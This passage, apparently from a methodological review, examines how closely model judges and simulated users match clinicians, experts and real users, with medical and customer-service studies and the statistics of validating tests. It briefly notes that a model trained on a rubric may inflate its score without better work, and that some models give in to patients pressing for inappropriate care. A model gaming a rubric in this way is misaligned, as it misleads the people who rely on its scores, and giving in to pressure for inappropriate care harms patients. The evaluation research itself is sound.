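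The grader may be biased, and more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and they cite evidence that models often favour their own answers. If the grader wrongly awarded OpenAI's models an extra 5% of comparisons, the error would be as large as many of the differences a tester wants to measure.

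The grader also has no internet access, runs only Python code, has limited ability to transcribe speech and handles other sounds poorly. It lacks some fonts, which changes how a few of the professionals' documents look. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable for such reasons and left them out of the 66% figure. Because the grader's limits determined which tasks were excluded, someone choosing a model for audio production or web research would learn little from the automated results.

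The grader agreed with experts most often on the weakest models, as experts did with each other. The 66% agreement rate was measured on models from 2025, so it may well be too high for today's much stronger ones. It also applies only to OpenAI's own grader. Anyone who relies on another automated version, such as GDPval-AA from the testing company Artificial Analysis, should check which model does the grading and how often it agrees with experts.

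### How closely judges match clinicians

Medicine has the most evidence on model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported how often a model judge agreed with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

Part of the variation comes from how researchers define agreement. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard is easy to meet because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either verdict will match at least one of them.

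A judge's agreement with experts also depends on the question it has to answer. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians when a judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four fixed categories. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed models for inappropriate care. A panel of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether each model had given in. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a judge, an eye specialist and a trainee rated answers for accuracy and completeness. The judge agreed with the two doctors more often than they agreed with each other on accuracy, but less often on completeness.

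*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging results. Six Rwandan clinicians and five model judges scored answers to community health workers' questions on eleven criteria, including logical reasoning, clear communication and the likely extent of harm, using a scale of 1 to 5. The clinicians scored independently and then discussed any scores more than a point apart. The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the eleven criteria.

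The table sets agreement between judges and experts beside agreement among the experts themselves.

| Source | What the judge decided | Measure | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SycoEval-EM* | Whether the model gave in to the patient | Kappa | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Accuracy of the answer | Kappa | 0.75–0.79 | 0.66 |
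| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Completeness of the answer | Kappa | 0.44–0.47 | 0.57 |
| Williams and colleagues | Scores from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria | Weighted kappa | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Whether a reply met a HealthBench criterion | Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Yan and colleagues | Whether a reply met a LiveMedBench criterion | Macro-F1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

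GPT-4.1 was the judge in both of the last two rows. It matches physicians on HealthBench and falls well short of them on LiveMedBench, even though its own score was slightly higher on LiveMedBench. The gap differs mainly because the physicians agreed with each other more on LiveMedBench. ProfBench fits the same pattern. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.76 there too, while experts who marked 1,127 of the items again reached a kappa of 0.91. (If yes and no were equally common, that would mean agreement on about 96% of items.) So a judge may be "as good as physicians" because the physicians disagree a lot, and the same judge may be clearly worse than experts on questions that the experts find easy.

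The LiveMedBench figures are also less certain than HealthBench's, because they come from two physicians and 292 criteria. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than a single physician can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, so the physicians' 0.89 is not a theoretical upper bound for the judge, although Yan and colleagues call it one.

### Yes-or-no criteria and overall scores

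Williams and colleagues say that HealthBench's team found GPT-4.1 equivalent to physicians on all 34 criteria tested. They attribute much of the difference between that result and their own to the rubrics. In HealthBench, the judge answers yes or no to whether a reply does a specific thing, such as naming a medicine and its dose. The Rwandan study uses a scale from 1 to 5 for how well an answer fits medical consensus. On that scale, two careful people could agree on everything an answer gets right and wrong and still give it different scores, such as 3 and 4.

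The two studies also measured different things. A judge that always scored answers half a point higher than the clinicians did would rank the answers in the same order but fail the 0.2-point test on every criterion.

Yan and colleagues made a more direct comparison in LiveMedBench by having model judges mark the same 50 cases with and without a rubric. The judges' scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54 with the rubric and 0.26 with a single overall judgement. The overall judgements were too generous to poor answers and sometimes missed dangerous ones, such as advice that overlooked a reason not to give a treatment. With 50 cases, the 0.54 could plausibly be anything from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the size of the rubric's advantage is uncertain. *Artificial Authority* supports the direction of the result, as it concludes from a review that judges come close to clinicians when they assess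 observable properties of an answer.

This is a good reason to break a vague criterion into specific ones where possible, but criteria that can't be broken down should stay in the rubric. If a hospital cares whether advice is reassuring without being dismissive, and model judges can't tell, clinicians should rate that part.

### Leniency, length and favouritism

Judges differ greatly in how strict they are. In the Rwandan study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the clinicians on eight of the eleven criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight. A 4.2 from one judge therefore can't be compared with a 4.2 from another, and any pass mark, such as "at least 4 for safety", has to be specific to one judge.

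Leniency is more harmful when it depends on what the answer gets wrong. In *SycoEval-EM*, one clinician judged that the model had avoided the issue in 5.3% of conversations, and the other in 10.5%. The panel of judges never used that label and credited models with an appropriate refusal more often than either clinician did. A model that dodges awkward questions would therefore look better than it is. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges assessed whether answers expressed enough uncertainty when important facts were missing. On a sample of 50 items, all four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians.

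Length also affects model judges' scores. The judges in the Rwanda study had instructions to ignore it, but most didn't. When an answer was longer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for both clinicians and GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Longer answers may be better, which would explain some of this effect, but the clinicians read the same answers and favored longer ones much less than Claude and Gemini did.

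Every judge except GPT-5 was also too lenient about irrelevant content. A model tuned to score well with such a judge would probably become more long-winded.

Yes-or-no criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a longer answer has more chances to mention something on the list. Wang and colleagues tested this on ProfBench by changing GPT-5's setting for how much it writes. Reports 31% shorter scored 3.0 points lower, and reports 32% longer scored 1.1 points higher. These changes are small compared with the differences between most models, but they could change the order of models with close scores.

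A model judge's bias towards its own model family is harder to measure, because that family's answers may be better. In the Rwandan study, the odds of a higher score were 1.66 times as great when Gemini judged answers from its own family, and 1.23 times as great when GPT-5 did. The odds were 2.65 times as great when clinicians judged other clinicians' answers. The clinicians may have been biased, or their colleagues may have known more about working in Rwanda.

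*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can change a ranking. Specialists compared AI tools on questions that users had asked OpenEvidence, one of the tools, and ranked OpenEvidence first. Three models then judged the same comparisons and mostly agreed with the specialists about the best tool, but not about the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly preferred its own answers. Ignoring ties, a tau of −0.20 means that GPT-5.5 put only 40% of pairs of tools in the same order as the specialists, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

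A much larger study reached a similar conclusion. According to Bokov and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that ratings by more than 400 physicians on real cases from several medical centres differed substantially from those of AI evaluators.

A simple precaution is to use a judge from a model family that isn't in the comparison. If every major family is included, the tester can run two judges from different families and treat any ranking that differs between them as unsettled.

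### Using several judges

Testers often combine several model judges into a jury and take the majority verdict or the average score. As with a panel of experts, this helps most when the judges err independently. But models are trained on much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured this on HealthBench and other data. One judge, a specialised decision model, gave 92 wrong verdicts on HealthBench. Three language models judged the same 92 items, and 55.8% of their verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with 27.5% if errors had been independent. No jury in the study was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. (The researchers identified the best judge from the same data, which gives it an advantage.)

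Other studies had similar results. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested model judges on replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. The best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the clinicians' consensus, and a jury of three had 0.74. In the comparison of clinical tools, the jury's tau was −0.07, and two of the single judges scored higher.

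Williams and colleagues' simple average of five judges matched clinicians on only one criterion of eleven. A weighted average matched them on five, one more than Claude alone, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores. The simple average did have one advantage in this study: it hardly changed when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, while most of the individual judges' ratings moved further from the clinicians'.

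*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports the most favourable result for juries. A jury's scores were closer to those of expert panels than the scores of a second set of human panels were. However, only 30 cases had a second human score, and the jury's kappa with the experts was between 0.22 and 0.44. The result may reflect how hard the cases were to score as much as the quality of the jury.

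It makes sense to compare a jury of models with its best member on some expert verdicts before paying for the jury. If the jury matches the experts no better than that member does, the money is better spent on more expert verdicts.

### Mistakes a judge can't recognise

A model judge misses some errors because it lacks the relevant knowledge. If a model wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will give that advice when acting as a doctor and approve it when acting as a judge. A different model used as the judge may make the same mistake.

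Experts can prevent many such errors by writing the necessary knowledge into the criterion. For example, they can replace "gives the correct dose of paracetamol for a child weighing 15 kg" with "gives a single dose of between 150 and 225 mg", so that the judge can check the answer without having to work out the dose. The second version takes longer to write, but the expert writes it only once and every later judge can use it.

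Model judges can give poor results when experts leave them to supply the knowledge. One of the eleven criteria in the Rwandan study was whether an answer avoided bias based on characteristics such as sex, age or ethnicity. Nearly all the judges gave every answer full marks on this criterion, including answers in which the clinicians saw a problem. A tester who looked only at those scores would conclude that the models being tested had no such bias.

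A judge's weakness can also look like a weakness of the models it judges. Bokov and colleagues tuned their judge's instructions separately for each criterion, using physicians' ratings, and tested it on cases that they hadn't used for tuning. On a scale from 0 to 3, it was off by an average of 0.50 points for treatment plans but 1.67 for the final clinical conclusion. A judge that gave every conclusion 1.5 could never be wrong by more than 1.5. (Their error measure includes a penalty, probably for missing scores, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

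The same judge then scored 3,040 reports by eight models and gave its lowest marks to the final conclusions. Bokov and colleagues say the conclusions are the main thing to improve. They may be right, but the judge's scores on this criterion are weak evidence for that claim.

Even with specific criteria, model judges do worse in some fields than in others. On ProfBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 87% in physics and 83% in consulting, but only 72% in finance and 70% in chemistry. Most of the other good judges had the same pattern. An average across fields can therefore hide poor judging in the one a tester cares about, so the finance figure is more useful to a bank than the average.

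### What a fixed rubric misses

Even a model judge that applies its rubric perfectly will miss errors that no criterion covers. A physician reading the same reply can notice such an error, for example an invented drug interaction that the rubric's writers didn't expect.

LiveMedBench's method for producing rubrics makes such omissions likely. Its cases come from online medical forums, and a small language model turns verified doctors' replies into criteria. The small model first assigns each case a theme and discards advice outside that theme, such as long-term dietary advice in an emergency. A tested model that correctly sends the patient to hospital but adds harmful dietary advice may therefore lose no points.

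Two physicians checked a sample of these criteria and approved 96% and 91% of them as accurate and relevant. Their check supports the criteria on the list but can't show which ones are missing. To find those, experts have to read answers without the rubric, note anything important, and compare their notes with the list. High-scoring answers are the best ones to read, because a tester is about to trust them. If one in ten contained a serious error that the rubric didn't cover, the chance of finding none in 30 answers would be about 4%.

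A rubric can also give good answers low scores. If a lawyer's criteria assume that the client should sue, a memo that finds a cheap way to settle may fail most of them. Experts will notice this if they also read some of the low-scoring answers.

Rubrics also go out of date. When medical guidelines or laws change, a model that follows the new rule loses points under a rubric based on the old one. LiveMedBench deals with this by adding new cases every week, which is affordable because a model writes the criteria. If physicians write the criteria, a tester might do better to date each one and have an expert review the old ones once a year.

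Developers may also use rubrics to train their models, which Wang and colleagues consider promising for professional work that has no single correct answer. But a model trained on a rubric will learn to mention everything on it, and its score may rise faster than the quality of its work. ProfBench keeps half of its tasks private, which makes training on them harder.

Correcting a rubric is cheap if the tester has kept the models' answers. The judge can mark the old answers against a new criterion for a few cents or dollars, which isn't possible with last year's human graders. The judge has to stay the same, though, or scores from different dates won't be comparable. LiveMedBench and *Does the Citation Matter?* both used GPT-4.1 in 2026, long after better models had appeared, because OpenAI had already checked it against physicians. An open-weight judge such as GPT-OSS-120B is safer because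 the tester can keep a copy. When changing judges, the tester should compare the new one with experts and have it re-mark all the saved answers.

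## Simulated users compared with real ones

An exam question gives the model all the facts it needs, chosen by someone who already knew which ones mattered. Patients describing their illnesses don't select the facts this way. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap" and points out that doctors close it by taking a history. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. To test whether a model can draw out the facts, a tester needs either a person who has them or a second model playing that person.

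### Setting up a simulated user

The instructions for a simulated user have to cover who it is, what it knows and when the conversation ends. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well models explain things to patients leaving hospital, defines who each simulated patient is by giving it a personality, levels of education and health literacy, and a good or bad memory.

Getting the facts right takes the most work, because a model playing a patient may invent symptoms. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits each fictional medical record into single facts, such as a headache, its duration of two weeks and bright light as its trigger. One model writes the patient's opening complaint, and another answers the doctor's questions from the list of facts. If the doctor asks about anything not on the list, the simulated patient makes up a plausible answer that doesn't contradict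 the listed facts. The software also checks the replies, so if a patient recorded as a non-smoker mentions cigarettes, it blocks the reply and has the model correct it.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the conversation stops when the simulated user signals that it has finished, or after six turns. This limit can affect the scores, because a model that asks one question at a time may run out of turns before it gives any advice. A high limit can raise the scores of models that ask more questions than a real patient would tolerate.

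Testers can use the same simulated patient or pupil with every model, then change one trait and rerun everything. *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate less clearly, and the diagnostic accuracy of two medical models fell by about 16 percentage points, from 78% to 63% in one case. Such an experiment would be very hard to run with real patients.

Researchers often ask experts to judge whether simulated users are realistic. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients in *DischargeBench* and rated how well each one fitted its persona. But Adak and colleagues consider surface plausibility the weakest form of validation. A simulated pupil may sound like a child and still learn from a hint that would confuse a real one, so they also want evidence that simulated pupils make the same errors as real pupils and respond to teaching in the same way. Such evidence can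 be difficult to get. Privacy rules restrict access to real medical consultations, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared simulated patients with human actors.

A more direct check is to give people and simulated users the same task and compare how they do.

### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues compared simulated users with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They collected the data between August and October 2024.

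Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student at the cinema with friends suddenly gets a very severe headache. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what to mention. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

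The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. All participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Each completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

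The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model. (If a third of the people using a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have.) The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

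Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed was a match, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so a longer list was more likely to be scored correct. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering directly may well have listed more. But the control group was scored under the same rule as the people with a model and still did better.

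### Where the information was lost

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, or about 69% on average. So about 26 points of the drop occurred because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 34 because the user's final answer left out a relevant condition the model had mentioned.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations to investigate the first loss. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the same dangerous headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one said it had started suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked about. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room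 and the other to get emergency care.

The second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. The models also gave users reasons to doubt their advice. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

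An expert or a model judge with a rubric could have given the model credit for mentioning the right condition in about 69% of these transcripts. Half of the users in those transcripts left the condition out of their answers, which the ratings would not have shown.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then tested whether two cheaper methods would have predicted these results. The first was a multiple-choice exam of 236 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the exam score with users' accuracy in identifying conditions and in choosing a course of action. The exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The exam scores were also largely unrelated to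 which scenarios people found hard. Some of the exam scores were imprecise because only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered the dangerous headache.

The second method used GPT-4o to simulate the patient, with instructions to act as if it had no medical knowledge, use ordinary language and not invent symptoms. It had ten conversations with each of the three models about each scenario, for a total of 300, and then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

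| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop in performance between the models alone and the people using them for identifying conditions, but none of the drop for choosing a course of action.

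An average that is too high would matter less if the simulated patients struggled with the same scenarios as people. To check this, the researchers fitted a line for each model to predict people's accuracy on each scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than another, people also did ten points better on average. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

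The slopes for the course of action may make the simulation look worse than it was. A slope depends on how widely the two sets of scores are spread as well as on their correlation:

slope = correlation × (spread of people's scores / spread of simulated scores)

The simulated scores were spread widely. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose correctly either every time or never. If people's scores were spread half as widely, a slope of 0.33 would mean a useful correlation of 0.66. The wide spread can't explain the slopes for conditions, because a slope of zero means a correlation of zero whatever the spread. All these estimates are imprecise, with margins of error between 0.25 and 0.51, because each rests on ten scenarios. They also compare scenarios rather than models, so they don't show whether simulation would pick the best model.

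The all-or-nothing scores show another weakness of this simulation. One model with one set of instructions made nearly the same decision ten times, whereas real people given the same scenario made different ones. A tester therefore can't use these ten runs to estimate how many patients a model would mislead.

### Scoring real users with an answer key

The Oxford study was cheap for an experiment with so many people. Participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and their pay came to between £700 and £800 per model. These figures exclude recruitment fees, computing and the doctors' time. The seven doctors did their work before the experiment began, so their time was a fixed cost, and nobody had to rate the conversations. Paying a doctor $200 an hour to spend five minutes rating each of the 1,800 conversations with models would have cost $30,000.

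In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid people $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer, to solve multiple-choice exam questions, mostly in maths, with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On its own, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than the smaller model. When people used the models, the gap was nine points, or five if they had first tried the question themselves.

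Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. In the others, it often failed because the user had asked a vaguer question or left out a number.

An answer key can replace raters when the user ends with a decision or a short answer, experts can agree beforehand on what is correct, and that result is what the tester wants to measure. Examples are a choice between self-care and calling an ambulance, and a maths test that a pupil takes afterwards without help.

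An answer key is much less useful for judging the conversation. A participant who ignores dangerous advice and calls an ambulance gets full marks, and a pupil can reach the right answer because the tutor gave it away. Nor can a key mark open-ended work such as a contract or a lesson plan. Keys also favour clear cases. The Oxford doctors rewrote their scenarios until the best course of action was unambiguous, so the results offer little evidence about cases where competent doctors would disagree.

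Even when the answer key is clear, users may disagree with it about whether a task succeeded. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people acted as customers of an airline or a shop and asked an AI agent to change a booking or return an order. Software then checked whether the agent had left the company's database in the correct state. The customers rated 71% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. They may sometimes have been wrong, since they couldn't see the database, but later audits also found faults in the tasks and the automatic check. When ratings and checks differ this often, it is worth reading some of the conversations before trusting either.

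### Simulated customers are too easy to help

Zhou and colleagues gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulated users, each based on a different model. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. GPT-5.2 is much newer than the models in the Oxford study, so the gap between results with simulated and real users didn't disappear with better models.

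The transcripts suggest why the simulated customers were easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. The simulated customers also complained less when the agent made a mistake.

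A more capable model doesn't reliably solve this. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, results and ratings matched people's. The best scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. The researchers also told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall score on a set of 50 tasks fell from 71 to 65.

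The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a shop's agent and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o succeeded in 67% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores from tests that use different simulators are therefore not comparable.

Averages can hide errors too. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The agent's success rate on them averaged 50% with simulated customers and 45% with people in the United States. But on the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 39%. Some of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably chance, because the agent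 may have failed all five trial runs of a task through bad luck and would do better in a sixth.

The simulation also matched some groups of users more closely than others. The agent succeeded in 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error across difficulty levels was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. A school or clinic that tests a model only with simulated users could easily miss a difference like this.

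### When simulation predicts people's ratings

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for simulated users. In the study, 107 paid participants held 909 conversations with nine models to get help with a maths problem or to write a document such as an email. People rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a model judge rated the simulated conversations.

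Simulated users with basic instructions wrote messages of about 90 words in the maths conversations, while real people averaged 16. The researchers then gave each simulated user a profile, taken from a real person's conversation, that described traits such as message length and how the person asked for clarification and gave feedback. This raised the correlation between the simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Each simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, while a human one cost $5.33 for maths and $6.50 for documents.

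When the judge rated the real maths conversations, its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with people's. Also replacing the real users with simulated ones lowered the correlation by only another 0.06. For documents, it fell more, from 0.89 to 0.70.

These correlations may be somewhat inflated. Someone with a poor tutor may ask for clarification more often, and a simulated user whose profile is based on that conversation would then do the same. The simulated rating would then reflect how the real conversation went. For documents, people gave all the models similar ratings except two weak ones, so a simulator could achieve a high correlation largely by rating those two lower.

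The simulation also predicted how satisfied adults were, which may differ from how well a tutor teaches. When Dou and colleagues used it to test 18 models, the simulated learners rated GPT-4o at 8.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8.36. In Google's arena for learning, where educators played the students, expert readers preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-4o in 82% of comparisons. Neither ranking disproves the other, because the settings differed (Dou and colleagues allowed Gemini almost no time to reason) and Google was testing its own model. But testers who want to predict teachers' judgements should validate the simulator against teachers.

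Training a simulator on real conversations can also help. Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their data and tested it on new questions. The correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on each question rose from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the assistant, and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama 3.1 8B. Before this training, the simulator predicted users' accuracy less well than asking the models the questions directly, which gave correlations of 0.49 and 0.61.

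Both methods first need conversations with real people. Collecting these can still be worth the cost, because the tester can use the resulting simulator on many later models. But if a later model asks more questions or withholds more answers, users may behave in ways that the original conversations didn't include, so the tester will need to recheck the simulator from time to time.

### Newer models and real illness

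The Oxford percentages don't describe today's models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do better. A model that asked when the headache started and gave one clear recommendation could reduce both losses they found.

The participants also weren't ill. A patient with gallstones knows where it hurts and has more reason to follow up a warning than a volunteer paid £2.25, but may also be frightened, tired or in too much pain to type. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than the volunteers did.

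Studies with real patients need more supervision. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation in a trial at one hospital. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped patients more than usual care would have.

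A laboratory experiment is a second case in which models' knowledge didn't clearly improve users' performance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, some of which had outscored experts on biology benchmarks, while the other half could use only the internet. Laboratory measurements showed whether each task had succeeded, so this study didn't need expert ratings either.

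Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models got further through the work, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Counting only finished work would have hidden this, so when few users are likely to finish, the answer key should also cover the intermediate steps.

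## Checking an automated test against expert ratings

In the Oxford study, exam scores were a poor guide to which medical scenarios people found hard, but in SimulatorArena, simulated learners predicted real users' ratings fairly well. A tester can find out which of these results a new test will resemble only by running it on models that experts have also rated. The tester has to decide what the test is for, evaluate several models both ways, compare the results in a way that fits that purpose, and repeat the process as models change.

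### Better answers, better models and good enough models

People use test scores to decide which of two answers is better, which of two models is better, and whether a model is good enough to use. A test can be accurate for one of these decisions but not the others.

A model judge that picks the better of two answers 60% of the time is nearly useless to a lawyer deciding which draft to send. But over thousands of answers, its errors may average out and leave the models in the right order. A judge may also be very good at choosing between two answers from the same model and still rank models wrongly because it overrates one company's style. A judge that inflates every model's scores by about the same amount, as GPT-4.1 did on ProfBench, can rank the models correctly but makes any pass mark too easy to reach.

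The Oxford slopes instead compare scenarios within a single model. In the invented example below, two models answer exam questions on three medical scenarios, and people then use each model for the same scenarios.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, exam | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Model A, users | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Model B, exam | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
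| Model B, users | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Within each model, the exam scores put the scenarios in exactly the reverse order, yet they put A ahead of B by the right margin. They are also 40 points too high for both models. So a slope of zero, or even a negative one, doesn't rule out a correct ranking of models. The Oxford study had only three models, and an exam whose scores were unrelated to users' results would put three models in the right order one time in six. It is still unclear whether medical exams rank models correctly for ordinary users. The study is much stronger evidence that an exam score is a poor estimate of how well those users will do.

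### Running the check

Before collecting any ratings, the tester should write down the decision to be made and the result that would justify relying on the test. A school choosing one tutor from 20 models might require the test to rank the teachers' favourite in its top three. A hospital screening out dangerous models might require the test to catch nearly all the models that doctors consider unsafe, even if it also rejects some good ones. The same test can meet one standard and fail another. In the comparison of clinical AI tools on real users' questions, model judges mostly agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the rest. That level of agreement would be enough for choosing the best tool but not for publishing a full ranking.

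The models in the check should resemble those the tester will later choose between. Each model's version, settings and instructions should be the same in both evaluations. Experts should review some work that failed the automated test as well as work that passed, so that they can find good work the test rejected and bad work it accepted.

Expert ratings are noisy, so even a perfect test won't match them exactly. To estimate how close it could come, the tester can split the panel into two random halves and correlate their average ratings of the models. If that correlation is h, a perfect test would correlate with the whole panel at about

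√(2h / (1 + h))

With h = 0.8 this is 0.94, so a test that reaches 0.85 is doing better than it looks.

Another useful check is whether the test matches expert ratings better than a ranking of the models by release date does. Newer models are usually better at most things, so a test that only detects newness adds no information beyond the release dates.

Finally, the tester can use the experts' ratings to measure how much worse the test's top-ranked model is than the experts' favourite, which a correlation doesn't show. If the experts rate the two models equally, choosing the test's top-ranked model does no harm.

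### How little a few models prove

Expert ratings are expensive, so these checks tend to involve four or five models. With five models, only a perfect match with the experts' order is significant at the usual 5% level. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so a worthless automated test has one chance in 120 of matching the experts' order exactly and one in 120 of reversing it. A two-sided significance test counts both, which gives a probability of 2/120, or 1.7%. Four other orders differ from the experts' only by swapping two adjacent models. Chance therefore produces a match at least that close in 5 cases out of 120, and the two-sided probability is 10/120, or 8.3%.

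With only four models, even a perfect match between the automated test's ranking and the experts' isn't statistically significant (p = 2/24, or 8.3%). With six, the test can swap two separate pairs of adjacent models and still agree significantly with the experts.

Testing more models narrows the uncertainty in a correlation slowly. An observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from 0.34 to 0.95 if it comes from ten models, and from 0.62 to 0.90 if it comes from 30. These ranges assume the models are independent. Five versions of Claude have much in common, so they provide less evidence than five models from different companies.

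Testers can easily get a high correlation by including some very weak models, but it won't tell them much about the leaders. Almost any test can distinguish a tiny model from a leading one. Calculated from the full table of results that Lelièvre and colleagues published, scores on the Pedagogy Benchmark have a standard deviation of 10.8 points across all 97 models and 1.1 points across the top ten. Let r be the correlation between exam scores and teachers' ratings over all the models, and u the ratio of the two standard deviations, here about 0.1. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation among the top ten is

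ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

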